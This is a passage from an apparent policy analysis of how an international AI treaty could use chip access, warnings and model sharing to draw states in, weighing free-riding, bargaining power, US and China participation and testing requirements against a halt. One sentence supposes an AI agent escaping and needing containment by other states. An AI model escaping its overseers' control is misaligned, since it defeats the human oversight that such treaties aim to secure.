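The mixed design works if chips alone are reason enough for states to join. If they are not, giving the warnings to non-parties could lead some states to stay out.

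However, threatening to withhold warnings would probably do little to persuade D to join, because A would want D to contain an escaped agent whether or not D had signed. A threat that A would not carry out gives D no reason to join, just as the threshold of eight fails if seven states would go ahead anyway. A therefore gives up very little bargaining power by promising warnings to everyone.

Chips are worth more to some states than to others. D has no use for thousands of advanced chips, so the offer would not persuade it to join, but D's absence does little harm. The offer could decide whether a state like E, which has money, electricity and ambition, joins. The design is weakest for the two leaders, the United States and China. The United States already controls much of the chip supply, and China may not believe the offer. To bring in either of them, the other would have to offer something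 else, such as inspections or matching limits.

The mixed design, like other clubs, suits a testing requirement much better than a halt. Under a halt, states would give up more by joining, and members would have fewer uses for the chips.

Giving non-parties access to finished models can weaken the reason to join more than giving them warnings, but less than giving them chips. A could give D's hospitals a medical model without weakening anyone's reason to join. If E received the same model unconditionally, it would have slightly less reason to join. A can avoid this by attaching the testing condition from the earlier sketch of an MFN clause. E would then have to accept the treaty's main burden to get the model, so it would no longer be free-riding on the tests, even if it never signed.
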